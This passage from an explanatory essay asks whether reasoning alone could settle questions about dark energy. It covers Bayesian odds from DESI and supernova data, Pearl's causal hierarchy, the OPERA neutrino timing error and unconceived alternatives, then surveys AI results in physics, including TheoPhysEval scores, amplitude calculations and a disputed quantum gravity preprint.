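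Better analysis greatly changed the strength of the evidence but did not settle the question. *Late Time Dynamical Dark Energy and the CMB-Distance Ladder Tension* (2026) found that the recalibrated supernovae deviate slightly more from a cosmological constant than Pantheon+ does, but still do not strongly exclude one.

### Why 3.2 sigma can mean odds of five to one

Popovic and colleagues also calculated that their 3.2 sigma result should move someone who began with even odds to only about 5 to 1 in favour of dark energy that changes over time. At the best-fitting w0 and wa, the data are about 850 times as likely as under Lambda-CDM. But a theory that allows many values of w0 and wa spreads its prior probability over all of them, and most fit the data badly. Averaging over them reduces the factor of 850 to about 5.

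A narrower range of allowed values would reduce the factor less. Camilleri and colleagues allowed w0 to be anywhere between −3 and −0.4, and wa between −3 and 2. If a physicist had good reasons to halve both ranges, and the best fit still lay well inside them, the odds would rise about fourfold, from 5:1 to about 20:1. Popovic and colleagues argue that reasonable choices of this kind will stop mattering once the data are decisive.

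The recalibration looks more important in these terms than it does in sigma. It cut the odds by a factor of about 33, from roughly 180 to 1. With the old odds, two physicists who gave changing dark energy a 10% and a 50% chance beforehand would have nearly agreed afterward, at 95% and 99% respectively. With the new odds, they end at 36% and 83%.

The mathematical description of dark energy also matters. In *Model-independent Constraints on Dark Energy Density*, Wang and Wang (2026) let the density take any value at five redshifts and joined the values with a smooth curve. The table compares this with three simpler descriptions that Popovic and colleagues tested.

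| Description | Extra adjustable numbers | Preference over Lambda-CDM |
|---|---|---|
| Constant w | 1 | none |
| Cosmological constant in slightly curved space | 1 | 2.3 sigma |
| w0 and wa | 2 | 3.2 sigma |
| Density free at five redshifts | 5 | 2.3 to 2.8 sigma |

The w0-wa description assumes that w changes linearly with the size of the universe, and nobody has a strong physical reason to expect that. Wang and Wang fit a more flexible curve and find a similar shape, with more dark energy than today at redshifts below about 1 and less at higher redshifts. They trace most of this shape to the disagreement between the galaxy ruler and the microwave background. Slightly curved space also reduces the disagreement, but Popovic and colleagues find it a little less probable, in Bayesian terms, than flat space with a cosmological constant.

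### One history, many theories

Suppose that future surveys measured X(z) perfectly and found that it changes. Physicists would still not know what dark energy is. Consider a scalar field, which has a kinetic energy K from its motion and a potential energy V. Its density is K + V and its pressure is K − V, so

K = (1 + w)ρ / 2 and V = (1 − w)ρ / 2,

where ρ is the density. For any history in which w stays between −1 and 1, these equations give the field's speed and potential energy at every moment, and from those a theorist can work out the shape of the slope it rolled down. Some scalar field therefore fits any such history exactly. The interacting dark energy of Petri and colleagues, which turns into dark matter or back again, can fit the same history.

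Phantom behaviour, in which w is below −1, would be more informative because it requires K to be negative, which is impossible for an ordinary field. Confirming that w was once below −1 would rule out the simplest class of theories. But several interacting fields, a modified law of gravity and an exchange of energy with dark matter are very different explanations, and any of them could make w appear to cross −1.

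The crossing may also come from the straight-line formula. In a *thawing* model, the field barely moves for most of cosmic history and starts to move only recently, so w stays near −1 and then rises. A straight line fitted to the recent rise continues below −1 at earlier times, even though the field's actual w never did. Avila and colleagues warn against using the formula to draw conclusions about the crossing or the fate of the universe.

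Measuring how cosmic structure grows could distinguish some of these theories. If general relativity is correct and dark energy is smooth, the expansion history determines how fast matter clumps. The growth rate is then close to Ωm^0.55, where Ωm is the matter density parameter at that time. In a theory where gravity leaks into an extra dimension, the exponent is about 0.68. When matter makes up 30% of the universe, structure grows about 15% more slowly in that theory for the same expansion history.

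Existing measurements of growth do not yet favor a particular theory. *Dark Energy Survey Year 6 Results* (Abbott, Adamow and colleagues, 2026) reports slightly less clumping in the survey's maps than the microwave background implies, a difference of 2.6 sigma in S8. In the survey's separate analysis of dark energy, letting w vary does not reduce this difference, so changing dark energy would not explain both anomalies.

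### Why is the energy of empty space so small?

Dark energy also poses a theoretical puzzle, called the *cosmological constant problem*. In quantum theory, each vibration of a field at frequency f has a minimum energy of hf/2, where h is Planck's constant, even in empty space. Summing these energies up to some maximum particle energy E gives an energy density that grows as E⁴. This matches the measured density of dark energy if E is about 0.002 electronvolts. But experiments have confirmed the theory up to about 10¹² electronvolts, and setting E that high gives a density more than 50 powers of ten greater than the measured one. The usual figure for the mismatch, 120 powers of ten, assumes that the theory holds up to the natural energy scale of quantum gravity.

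Einstein's equations allow a constant that could cancel this energy. But the two values have no known connection, and they would have to match to more than 50 decimal places while still leaving a small remainder. Physicists have looked for a mechanism that would make them cancel automatically, but Steven Weinberg showed in 1989 that a broad class of such mechanisms fails unless its parameters are tuned just as precisely.

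Reasoning has a better chance of explaining what dark energy is than of settling whether w is changing. The conflict is between two well-tested theories, as it was for Einstein and Dirac, and physicists already know to about 1% the number they have to explain. A theory that predicted this number without any adjustable constant would be very impressive, provided that its inventor had not tried thousands of others first. The swampland conjectures and Weinberg's argument from the existence of galaxies are two attempts to constrain it by reasoning.

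The similar densities of dark energy and matter today may also be less puzzling than they look. Physicists often find the similarity suspicious because matter was once far denser and will become far thinner. Avila and colleagues answer that dark energy has exceeded matter for a quarter of the universe's history, so it is not much of a coincidence that we live in such a period.

Solving the cosmological constant problem might still leave dark energy unidentified. If some principle makes the energy of empty space exactly zero, something else must be driving the acceleration, perhaps a field that has not yet reached its lowest energy. A theorist working only from existing data would not know whether to derive the observed density as a permanent constant or as the temporary value of a changing field. Measuring w would help distinguish between the two.

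### What the next surveys could show

| Survey | State in December 2026 | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| DESI | five-year survey finished in 2026, analysis due in 2027 | a more precise ruler from five years of data, up from three |
| Euclid | first large set of images and catalogues public, cosmology products due in mid-2027 | the ruler at high redshift, and lensing maps that show how structure grows |
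| Rubin | ten-year survey | about a million Type Ia supernovae, up to a redshift of 1.1 |
| Roman | two-year supernova programme | about 15,000 supernovae, up to a redshift of 3, and the ruler at high redshift |

DESI's remaining observations are already on disk, so the strong claim applies to them. A faster analyst could get the answer from them now instead of in 2027, but it may not be decisive. Going from three years of data to five should shrink the random errors by a factor of about 1.3. Even if every error in the combined analysis shrank that much and the best fit stayed the same, the significance would rise only from 3.2 sigma to about 4.1.

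Euclid, a European space telescope, provides a similar test. On 12 November 2026 it released images, spectra and catalogues from about 13 months of observations, covering more than 900 million galaxies in 1,900 square degrees of sky, about 14% of the area it will eventually survey. telescoper (2026) explains in *Euclid DR1-Foundation* that the release leaves out the galaxy and lensing maps that cosmologists need, so there will be no official cosmology results before mid-2027. Wang and Wang expect Euclid and Roman to test the evidence from the galaxy ruler by measuring the ruler at redshifts of about 1 and above. If the new measurements agree with the microwave background under Lambda-CDM, most of the apparent change in dark energy will disappear.

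The Vera Rubin Observatory in Chile and NASA's Nancy Grace Roman Space Telescope will observe far more supernovae, but a larger sample alone will not be enough. In Unite, random errors and known systematic errors each contribute 0.015 to the uncertainty in a measure of the recent acceleration, and they combine to give 0.021. An unlimited number of supernovae with the same systematic errors would reduce the total uncertainty only to 0.015.

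Anumba, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-induced Systematics in SALT3 Training and Their Impact on Dark Energy Constraints*, simulated both surveys to test how accurate their calibration must be. Uncertainties of about 0.5% in brightness and half a nanometre in the filters' wavelengths cut the figure of merit roughly in half. The resulting errors vary smoothly with redshift, in almost the same way as the effect of a real change in dark energy, so analysts cannot use the supernovae themselves to correct them. Even a perfect reasoner with a million supernovae would need separate measurements of the telescopes and of standard stars.

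If these surveys agree at well over 5 sigma that w is changing, they will have ruled out the cosmological constant, and measurements of the growth of cosmic structure may rule out several of its replacements. If they find w ever closer to −1, a cosmological constant will become more probable, but a field that rolls slowly enough would give the same results.

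## What does experiment supply besides more data?

Most of the surveys due in the next few years will make existing catalogues larger and more precise. Experiments also let researchers change something and see what follows, track down a fault in an instrument, come across something no theorist had imagined, or test a theory on results its inventor had never seen. Anyone who defends the strong claim has to explain how a reasoner could do without these.

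### Seeing and doing

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels: seeing, doing and imagining. A question about seeing is how often people who take aspirin lose their headaches. A question about doing is whether my headache would go away if I took an aspirin. A question about imagining is whether I would have recovered anyway, given that I took one and recovered. Pearl writes P(y | x) for the probability of y in cases where x happened, and P(y | do(x)) for the probability of y if someone intervened to make x happen.

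These two probabilities can support opposite conclusions. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) describes an imaginary drug. Of the patients who take it, 74% survive, compared with 32% of the others. But if doctors gave it to everyone, 25% would survive, and if they gave it to nobody, 40% would. The drug helps people with a natural resistance to the disease and kills everyone else. Doctors prescribe it mainly to patients with high blood pressure, who in this population all have that resistance.

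Bareinboim and colleagues prove, in the *causal hierarchy theorem*, that almost any system of causes has this gap, so complete knowledge at one level leaves some questions at the next level open. "Almost any" means that a system drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero chance of being an exception. The gap between seeing and doing has no exceptions.

A case with only two variables shows why. Suppose that medical records list whether each patient took a drug and whether the patient recovered, and that all four combinations are equally common. The drug may be useless. But the records would look exactly the same if there were four hidden types of patient, each making up a quarter of the total:

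| Hidden type | Took the drug | Recovered | Would recover on the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, with a certain gene | yes | yes | yes |
| Robust, without the gene | no | yes | yes |
| Frail, with the gene | no | no | yes |
| Frail, without the gene | yes | no | no |

If everyone took the drug, 75% of these patients would recover if it works and 50% if it is useless. A billion records would not show which is true, even with unlimited computing power. A doctor who gave the drug to about 50 randomly chosen patients would typically get odds of 1,000 to 1 in favor of the right answer.

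A reasoner who trusts simple theories can reasonably bet against the hidden types, because they have to balance perfectly to imitate a useless drug. But the drug that kills most people needs no such coincidence. Assumptions about what causes what can also allow a reasoner to work out effects from observations. *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion* (2026) discusses how to do this when an experiment would be unethical or too expensive. Physics is in a better position than medicine here. Bareinboim and colleagues point out that physicists often know the underlying mechanisms quite precisely, and someone who knows a mechanism can calculate what any intervention would do.

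Cosmologists cannot remove the dark matter from a galaxy to see how its stars would move, so they rely on mechanisms that other physicists have established in laboratories, such as how light scatters off electrons and how nuclei fuse. They also look for natural events that make changes they cannot make, such as the collision in the Bullet Cluster, which separated the gas from most of the mass. For dark matter and dark energy, though, gravity is the only established mechanism they can use.

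A detector would let physicists intervene, at least on their own equipment. If an axion cavity picked up a faint microwave signal, they could switch off the magnet. A signal from axions would disappear, while interference from a radio transmitter would not.

### A loose cable

Experimenters spend much of their time ruling out mistakes. They shield a detector from other sources of signal, calibrate it with known signals, hide the result from themselves until they have decided how to analyze the data, and repeat the measurement by another method. A mistake from 2011 shows what each precaution can and cannot do.

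OPERA, a neutrino detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, recorded neutrinos from CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, about 730 kilometres away. Light would cover that distance in about 2.4 thousandths of a second. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011) reported that the neutrinos arrived 60.7 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) sooner than light would have. The result had a significance of 6.0 sigma, well above the usual standard for a discovery.

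The team had been careful. They knew the distance to within 20 centimetres, and the Swiss and German national measurement institutes had calibrated and checked the link between the clocks at the two ends. They also did the analysis blind, using settings from 2006 they knew were out of date. The neutrinos then appeared to arrive an absurd 1,048.5 nanoseconds early, so nobody could tell whether a choice in the analysis was pushing their speed towards or away from that of light. The team put in the corrections, which removed 987.8 nanoseconds, only after finishing the calibrations. The result was much the same by day and by night, and at high and low energies. The team listed twelve possible sources of error, totalling 7.4 nanoseconds. They allowed 1.0 nanosecond for the optical fibres at Gran Sasso.

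There were good reasons to doubt the result. Neutrinos from a supernova seen in 1987 had travelled at the speed of light to within two parts in a billion. At the speed OPERA reported, they would have reached Earth about four years before the light. The comparison was not conclusive, because the supernova neutrinos had much lower energies than the CERN neutrinos. A good reasoner could have concluded, as many physicists did, that OPERA had probably made a mistake, but could not have identified the mistake from the published numbers. Over a fixed distance, a constant clock error shifts the arrival times exactly as a faster neutrino would, so both explanations fit the published times equally well.

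More data of the same kind did not help either. Critics had worried that CERN's particle bursts were too long for the neutrinos to be timed accurately, so the team repeated the measurement with very short bursts. *New Chance for Researches on Lorentz Violation* (2012) reports that twenty neutrinos again arrived about 60 nanoseconds early.

The cause was a badly connected optical cable, 8.3 kilometres long, that carried the time from a satellite receiver outside to the detector underground. According to *Some Considerations on Neutrinos and on the Measurement of their Velocity* (2013), the bad connection delayed the signal by 73 nanoseconds and was present for all the data the team took from 2009 to 2011, including the first test with short bursts. A smaller error in another clock partly cancelled the delay.

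Other instruments confirmed the diagnosis. A few muons, particles produced by cosmic rays, had passed almost horizontally through both OPERA and a neighbouring detector called LVD. *Uncertainties in Constraints from Pair Production on Superluminal Neutrinos* (2012) reports that these muons showed the two detectors' clocks had been about 73 nanoseconds out of step from the middle of 2008 to the end of 2011. It also reports that a third detector, ICARUS, timed seven neutrinos from CERN travelling at the speed of light. OPERA repeated its measurement in May 2012 with better timing. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (2012) gives a difference of 0.6 nanoseconds between the neutrinos' travel time and light's, with an error of about 3 nanoseconds.

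The muons lend the strong claim some support. Both detectors had already recorded them, so a reasoner with the full archives might have noticed, without any new measurement, that the clocks disagreed and when the disagreement began. That would have been enough to discredit the result. But somebody had to inspect the cable to find out why the clocks disagreed.

### Theories nobody has thought of

In 1862 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, worked out how long the Sun could have been shining. If it burned like coal, it would last only a few thousand years. The best source of heat that Kelvin knew of was gravity, which releases energy as matter falls together. A ball of mass M and radius R that gives off energy at a rate L can shine in this way for roughly

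t = GM² / RL,

which for the Sun is about 30 million years. Kelvin allowed for a denser centre and concluded that the Sun had probably not lit the Earth for as long as 100 million years. Many geologists thought the Earth needed much more time than that, and they were right, because it is about 4.5 billion years old.

Kelvin's arithmetic was fine, but the Sun's true energy source was not on the list. The first clue came by accident in 1896, when Henri Becquerel was testing whether sunlight made uranium salts emit rays and found that the salts darkened a wrapped photographic plate even in a dark drawer. The study of this radioactivity led to the discovery of the atomic nucleus. In 1920 Francis Aston's measurements showed that a helium atom weighs slightly less than four hydrogen atoms, and Arthur Eddington suggested that the Sun shines by turning hydrogen into helium.

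In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly accepted the best theory they knew of when the evidence equally supported one that nobody had yet thought of. He calls this the *problem of unconceived alternatives*. His main examples come from the study of heredity. Darwin, for instance, seems never to have considered that parents and children might resemble each other because the same inherited material shapes both. If past scientists missed such alternatives so often, present ones are probably missing some too.

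Experiments can reveal that a list of theories is incomplete. Suppose a physicist gives a 99% chance to the theories on the list and 1% to "something else". An experiment then produces a result with a probability of only 0.1% under every theory on the list. If the physicist thinks an unknown theory would give such a result 10% of the time, the chance of "something else" rises from 1% to about 50%. The 10% is a guess, because nobody can calculate a likelihood for a theory that does not exist yet. This is one reason physicists want the surprising result itself, which gives them something definite to explain.

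One reply is that a far abler reasoner would think of far more alternatives. Stanford's evidence is about human beings, and it does not show that no reasoner could have thought of the missing theories. Kelvin's case partly supports this reply. James Clerk Maxwell published the laws of electromagnetism in 1865, and a reasoner who derived special relativity from them would have learned that mass is a form of energy. The Sun's mass is equivalent to enough energy to keep it shining at its present brightness for trillions of years. Together with the geologists' evidence, this would have strongly suggested that Kelvin had missed something.

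But the reasoner would still have needed to find out how the Sun releases that energy. In 1865 nobody had evidence that atoms have nuclei, let alone that nuclei can fuse. Fusion might have been one of many possibilities, with little reason to prefer it to the others. A reasoner who can imagine more theories is less likely to accept a wrong one too confidently, but each additional theory that fits the data makes the question harder to settle.

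### Does it matter who knew what, and when?

Physicists are often more impressed when a theory predicts a new result than when it explains a known one. Philosophers disagree about whether they should be. *Prediction versus Accommodation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) traces the dispute to the nineteenth century, when William Whewell held that a theory could not predict a surprising result by chance and John Stuart Mill answered that such predictions impress only the ignorant.

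The best case for prediction is a thought experiment by Patrick Maher. One person writes down the results of 100 coin tosses in advance, and the first 99 turn out to be right. Another watches the same 99 tosses, records them and guesses the last one. Both say that the last toss will be heads. It seems reasonable to trust the first person much more, because the second has shown only an ability to copy. The chance of getting 99 tosses right by luck is about 1 in 6 × 10²⁹, so the first person almost certainly has some way of knowing the results.

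John Maynard Keynes thought that the special value of prediction was an illusion. He argued that people who propose a theory before the data come in usually have some other reason for believing it, and that this reason makes the theory more credible. Theories can also gain strong support from the data used to build them. Colin Howson gives the example of an urn that contains black and white tickets. If someone draws 1,000 tickets, putting each one back, and 300 are black, the draws strongly support the hypothesis that about 30% of the tickets are black, even though the hypothesis was chosen to fit them.

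Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober seem to offer the best way to reconcile these views. Data always contain some random error, and a theory with enough adjustable numbers can fit that error along with the real pattern. Such a theory is *overfitted* and will do badly on new data. If we can examine a theory and count its adjustable numbers, we can correct for overfitting directly, and it does not matter when the theorist saw the data. But if we do not know how someone arrived at a theory, a successful prediction is evidence that it was not overfitted.

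This matters a great deal for AI because a language model is trained on much of the scientific literature, and its developers may be unable to list everything it was trained on. The answer to a test question may be in the training data, a problem called *leakage*. Suppose a model produces a theory that puts dark energy's share of the universe at 70%. That number appears thousands of times in its training data, which may have biased it towards arguments that lead to 70%, much as Eddington found a reason to add one to 136. The physicist writing in Science 2.0 adds that developers may have used a known result, directly or indirectly, to evaluate and improve the model.

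That essay proposes a stricter test, in which an AI system predicts numerical values, with uncertainties, before the data exist. Its developers record the prediction publicly, and independent experimenters then check it. If rival theories would match such a prediction by luck one time in ten, three independent successes would multiply the odds in the new theory's favour by 1,000.

The proposal is slightly stricter than necessary. The reasoner must not have used the data, but it does not matter when a telescope recorded them. For example, an AI system could publish a prediction now for DESI's unpublished five-year results. This would test the system without any new observation. If people could follow every step of the theory and confirm that nothing in it had been adjusted to fit the data, they might not need even that test.

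Passing the test would not, however, favour one theory over others that made the same prediction. False assumptions have also led to true predictions. Critics of the view that successful theories must be roughly true cite Ptolemy's astronomy, which put the Earth at the centre, and some of the assumptions Le Verrier and Adams used to find Neptune.

### Galileo's falling bodies

A rationalist can object that some knowledge of nature seems to come from thought alone. James Robert Brown's *Why Thought Experiments Transcend Empiricism* gives Galileo's argument about falling bodies as the best example. Aristotle held that heavier things fall faster. If we tie a light musket ball to a heavy cannonball, the light ball should hold the heavy one back, so the pair should fall more slowly than the cannonball alone. But the pair is heavier than the cannonball, so it should also fall faster. Aristotle's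 theory therefore contradicts itself, and the natural way to resolve the contradiction is to conclude that everything falls at the same rate.

Brown argues that Galileo used no new observations to move from the old theory to the new one. The conclusion is not a truth of logic either. Things might have fallen at rates that depended on their colour, and this would involve no contradiction, because tying two red things together does not make a redder thing. Brown therefore considers the conclusion *a priori* knowledge of nature, or knowledge that does not rest on experience, and suggests that the mind can grasp some laws of nature much as it grasps mathematical truths. If so, the strong claim can appeal to a source of knowledge that is not limited by recorded data.

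John Norton, in *Why Thought Experiments do not Transcend Empiricism*, replies that thought experiments are ordinary arguments in picturesque form. They can only transform what people already know, and they go wrong when a premise is false or a step is faulty. Norton supports this with pairs of thought experiments that lead to opposite conclusions. One pair concerns a helicopter rotor, whose lift is the mass of air it pushes down each second times the speed of that air. Doubling the rotor's radius makes it sweep four times the area. If it also turns half as fast, it moves twice as much air at half the speed, so the lift is unchanged. If this is repeated for ever, the result is an infinitely large rotor that does not turn but still has lift. But a rotor of ordinary size that does not turn has no lift, and doubling its size for ever does not give it any. Both arguments are easy to picture,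 but picturing them is not enough to tell which one to trust, so somebody has to find the faulty step.

Brown accepts that thought experiments can mislead. The Roman poet Lucretius argued that space must be infinite, because a spear thrown at its edge would either fly on or hit something beyond it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* (1996) explains that this argument fails because space could be finite and have no edge, just as a circle has a finite length but no end.

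Norton's account seems more plausible, because it explains both the successes and the failures of thought experiments without assuming a special faculty of the mind. It also allows the rationalist to claim that people can learn a good deal by reasoning from what they already know. Aristotle knew everything that Galileo's argument requires, yet the argument took nearly two thousand years to become well known. Physicists may be able to construct similar arguments from what they already know about gravity and quantum theory.

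Galileo's argument works only if the rate of fall depends on something that adds up when bodies are joined, as weight does. If aluminium fell slightly faster than iron, a piece of each tied together could fall at a rate in between, and there would be no contradiction. Physicists have therefore had to measure whether different materials fall alike. Measurements aboard the French satellite MICROSCOPE showed that titanium and platinum do, to within a few parts in 10¹⁵. Astronomers test separately whether dark matter falls at the same rate as ordinary matter, by checking whether the stars in small galaxies lag behind the dark matter there as both fall towards larger galaxies.

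## What has AI reasoning achieved in physics so far?

Mathematicians do not have to measure anything to find out whether a theorem is true. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, released the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean. Lean is a programming language in which a computer checks every step, so people do not need to read the whole proof. Singal recounts in *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman Who “Debunked” The Claude-Alpöge Riemann Proof* that the organisations behind Lean and its main library of proved results declared full confidence in the proof a day later. A graduate student in physics claimed to have found a fatal flaw, but the proof has held up.

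People still have to check that the code proves the intended theorem. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper does not match the Lean code released with it. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

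Physicists have no equivalent of the proof checker Lean, because a computer cannot check a theory's premises against nature. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, the type of theory that describes every known force except gravity, exists in the strict sense that mathematicians require. Many physicists consider this barely relevant, since the theory's predictions already match experiments. The same 1,147 pages include a theory with a symmetry called SU(5), which OpenAI described as "a unified completion of the Standard Model of particle physics". Peter Woit objects in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that it has no Higgs field and nothing to do with the Standard Model. SU(5) is also the symmetry of Georgi and Glashow's grand unified theory, which predicted that protons decay, something nobody has observed. Such a theory could be proved consistent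 even if protons never decay, and it would then be what Science 2.0 calls a coherent theory of a universe that is not ours.

### Problems with known answers

AI systems have improved rapidly at the parts of physics that resemble mathematics. *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (February 2025) tested them on 57 new problems, from undergraduate to research level. They failed most of the research-level ones, and the paper described the best models as of limited use to researchers.

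Twenty months later, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *TheoPhysEval*. Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist in Bengaluru, and his collaborators asked experts for the hardest problems they could supply with unpublished answers that were easy to verify but hard to guess. They collected 50 problems, on topics from fluid flow to black holes. A leading expert in the right specialty could typically solve one in about a day.

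Many of the problems are variations on published work. In one, the solver has to find a paper about a black hole in five dimensions, adapt its equations to four, and write a program that solves them and handles the points where they become infinite. Nearly every answer is a number, so the team did not need another AI system to judge whether two formulas were equivalent. Each agent got a single prompt and no hints, and tried every problem once with web search and once without.

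| Agent | Solved with web search | Solved without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

GPT-6 Astra's answers cost less than $3 each. Losing web search made little difference to most agents, which suggests that they have memorised much of the research literature. (Some of the experts had used AI tools to work out their solutions, so the team could not rule out that the models had already come across some of the answers.)

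Astra initially scored nearly 90%. The team then showed it the experts' solutions to the problems it had apparently got wrong and asked it to find its mistakes. Understanding AI reports that Astra's replies placed the errors in the experts' solutions instead. The experts rechecked their work and found subtle errors, and in every case their corrected answer agreed with Astra's. This procedure could not reveal a mistake that Astra and an expert had both made, but the result is still strong evidence that Astra calculates at least as reliably as the people who set the problems. Andreas Karch of the University of Texas at Austin, who wrote one of the faulty solutions, now has Astra check one of his old papers each day, and it finds something to correct in nearly all of them.

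Other tests have proved unreliable too. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts re-graded leading physics benchmarks and found that the evaluations were broken and the best models were already close to the maximum score. Low scores on those benchmarks are therefore poor evidence that AI systems cannot do physics.

Raju does not plan a second version of his test, because harder problems would be open research. *OpenProblemBench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) consists of 82 such unsolved problems from mathematics and theoretical physics. It includes only problems for which people can check the decisive mathematical or computational claims in a proposed solution, so the identity of dark matter would not qualify.

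### New results about particles

AI systems have also produced new results. Several concern *scattering amplitudes*, which physicists square to get the probability that colliding particles will fly apart in a particular way. For gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, theorists had long thought that one class of these amplitudes was zero in the simplest approximation. In early 2026, four physicists working with OpenAI's models showed that these amplitudes can be nonzero.

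Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026) reports that Andrew Strominger of Harvard had been stuck on the problem when GPT-5.2 Pro proposed a formula, which a more powerful internal model proved in 12 hours. The physicists then spent a week checking the result by hand. Strominger said that he and his colleagues might have found the trick themselves the next day, or never. OpenAI's *Extending single-minus amplitudes to gravitons* (2026) announced a similar result for gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity. According to Latent Space, that work took less than three days to generate and three weeks to verify.

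Outsiders wanted to know more about how the models had been used. In *About the OpenAI Amplitudes Paper, but Not as Much as You'd Like* (2026), published on his blog 4gravitons, Matt von Hippel complains that neither the paper nor the press release answers most of the obvious questions. Von Hippel, who used to calculate amplitudes for a living, later challenged AI companies to solve one of the field's big outstanding problems. One of his suggestions was a calculation to nine *loops*. Each loop adds a smaller correction to an amplitude and takes enormously more work than the one before.

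Woit's *Some HEP-TH News* describes how Anthropic took up the challenge. Its staff asked Claude which of the problems it was most likely to solve, then told it to compute the nine-loop amplitude for six particles and to keep working while they slept. Claude produced an answer using one or two thousand dollars' worth of computing, and Lance Dixon, an expert on these calculations, had ways to validate it. Claude apparently used known methods. The calculation was in a theory called N = 4 super Yang–Mills, which is a highly symmetrical relative of the theory of gluons and does not describe our universe. Physicists study it partly in the hope of finding a better way to formulate theories that do.

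In October Nathaniel Craig, a particle theorist visiting OpenAI, used GPT-6 Astra on a more realistic problem. Physicists calculate the effects of the strong force by replacing continuous space and time with a grid of points. For about fifty years they have lacked an accepted way to do this for the weak force, which acts differently on left-handed and right-handed particles. Martin Lüscher solved a simpler version in 1998. Craig proposed a strategy for extending Lüscher's result to cases that include the Standard Model, and Astra led the proof, which went through several rounds of revision with Craig and outside experts. Woit notes in *AI and Chiral Fermions* that Craig had apparently never published on this kind of grid. Astra supplied expertise that Craig would otherwise have needed from a mathematician.

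In all of these cases the theory already existed, and the open question was what followed from it. Calculating similar consequences for dark matter, such as the mass an axion should have, would help experimenters a great deal, as the modest claim predicts.

### The quantum gravity preprint

In late November, *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone* (Chandrasekaran, 2026) proposed something much more ambitious, a quantum theory of gravity in four dimensions. Venkatesa Chandrasekaran is at Stanford and also works for OpenAI. In the acknowledgements he credits GPT-6 Astra with helping to develop several of the calculations and proofs over many months, using about 400 million tokens (the fragments of text that language models process). He says in Exame's *Pesquisador da OpenAI usa GPT-6 Astra para propor teoria da gravidade quântica* (2026) that the scientist in such a collaboration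 chooses the question, sets the physical assumptions and judges the answers.

The usual approach starts from a fixed spacetime and studies small quantum ripples in it. Chandrasekaran starts from a *causal diamond*, the region a signal can pass through on its way from one event to a later one. Light rays from the two events form its boundary. He solves Einstein's constraints on that boundary, turns what remains into a quantum theory, and joins diamonds to build larger regions.

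The preprint's best-known result is a finite answer for the creation and annihilation of a pair of gravitons. Physicists normally calculate such things as a series in powers of Newton's constant G, and infinities appear. A simple integral shows how an infinity can come from the method alone:

∫₁^∞ dk / [k(1 + Gk)] = ln(1 + 1/G).

For G = 0.01 the answer is about 4.6. But expanding the left side in powers of G before integrating gives ∫ dk/k as the first term, which is infinite. Chandrasekaran claims that the graviton calculation goes wrong in a similar way and that doing the sum at a fixed G solves the problem. He also claims that a diamond of limited size has a finite number of possible states, that the theory gives the accepted formula for the entropy of a black hole, and that Einstein's equations emerge at low energies.

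Oppenheim (2026), in *Has AI come for quantum gravity?*, calls it a paper by a serious physicist that does not come close to establishing such a theory. Jonathan Oppenheim, of University College London, accepts the classical part of the work. His objections are to the quantum part:

- The proof that a diamond has finitely many states assumes something equivalent to its conclusion.
- The entropy comes from an older mathematical argument and not from counting a black hole's microscopic states.
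- The theory should not depend on the choice of coordinates, which is the central symmetry of general relativity, but the paper imposes this as an axiom without showing that the axioms are consistent.
- The derivation of Einstein's equations relies on an energy operator that the paper never constructs.

Oppenheim also had a group of Claude agents list the known obstacles to this type of theory and check the paper against them. They listed 21 and judged that the paper solves one minor obstacle, sidesteps seven, handles six by assumption and does not mention the other seven. He has not checked every detail of their work and, as Xataka's *Llevamos décadas tratando de unir la relatividad y la física cuántica* points out, he has a rival theory. But other physicists can check the specific steps he disputes. Xataka adds that the preprint itself describes one step, on the existence of states inside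 the diamond, as heuristic. In atdotde's *Quantum Gravity Solved?* (2026), a physics blogger who went through the paper with Claude also found important issues to address before anyone could claim success.

Woit dismissed the preprint as worthless. When a reader replied that it was clearly written, he answered that he had seen thousands of similar claims about quantum gravity fail, and asked why anyone should waste time on this one. His argument rests on the low prior probability that such a claim is right. Suppose that probability is 1 in 1,000. If a correct theory used to be 20 times as likely as a wrong one to come with a long, fluent and technically competent paper, a theory presented that way had about a 2% chance of being right. If AI can now make almost any theory look competent, the ratio might fall to 2, and the chance to 0.2%. A theorem with a Lean proof avoids this problem because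 the proof can be checked by computer, however good or bad the paper looks.

The Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita quotes a kinder view from the physicist Nirmalya Kajuri, who finds the project interesting and says it contains an amount of work that would once have taken years. It also quotes Hontas Farmer, the physicist who wrote the Science 2.0 essay, who objects that the paper offers no testable hypotheses.

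It is hard to think of an observation that would test the new theory. If areas in nature come in steps, the steps are presumably no larger than about the Planck area, 2.6 × 10⁻⁷⁰ square metres, which is about 10⁴⁰ times smaller than the cross-section of a proton. The black hole entropy is no easier to check. For a black hole as heavy as the Sun, it is about 10⁷⁷, and the correction that Chandrasekaran calculates would change it by a few hundred at most. The physicist Ashoke Sen had already obtained the same correction by another method, so even a perfect measurement would not favour the new theory over the older approach.

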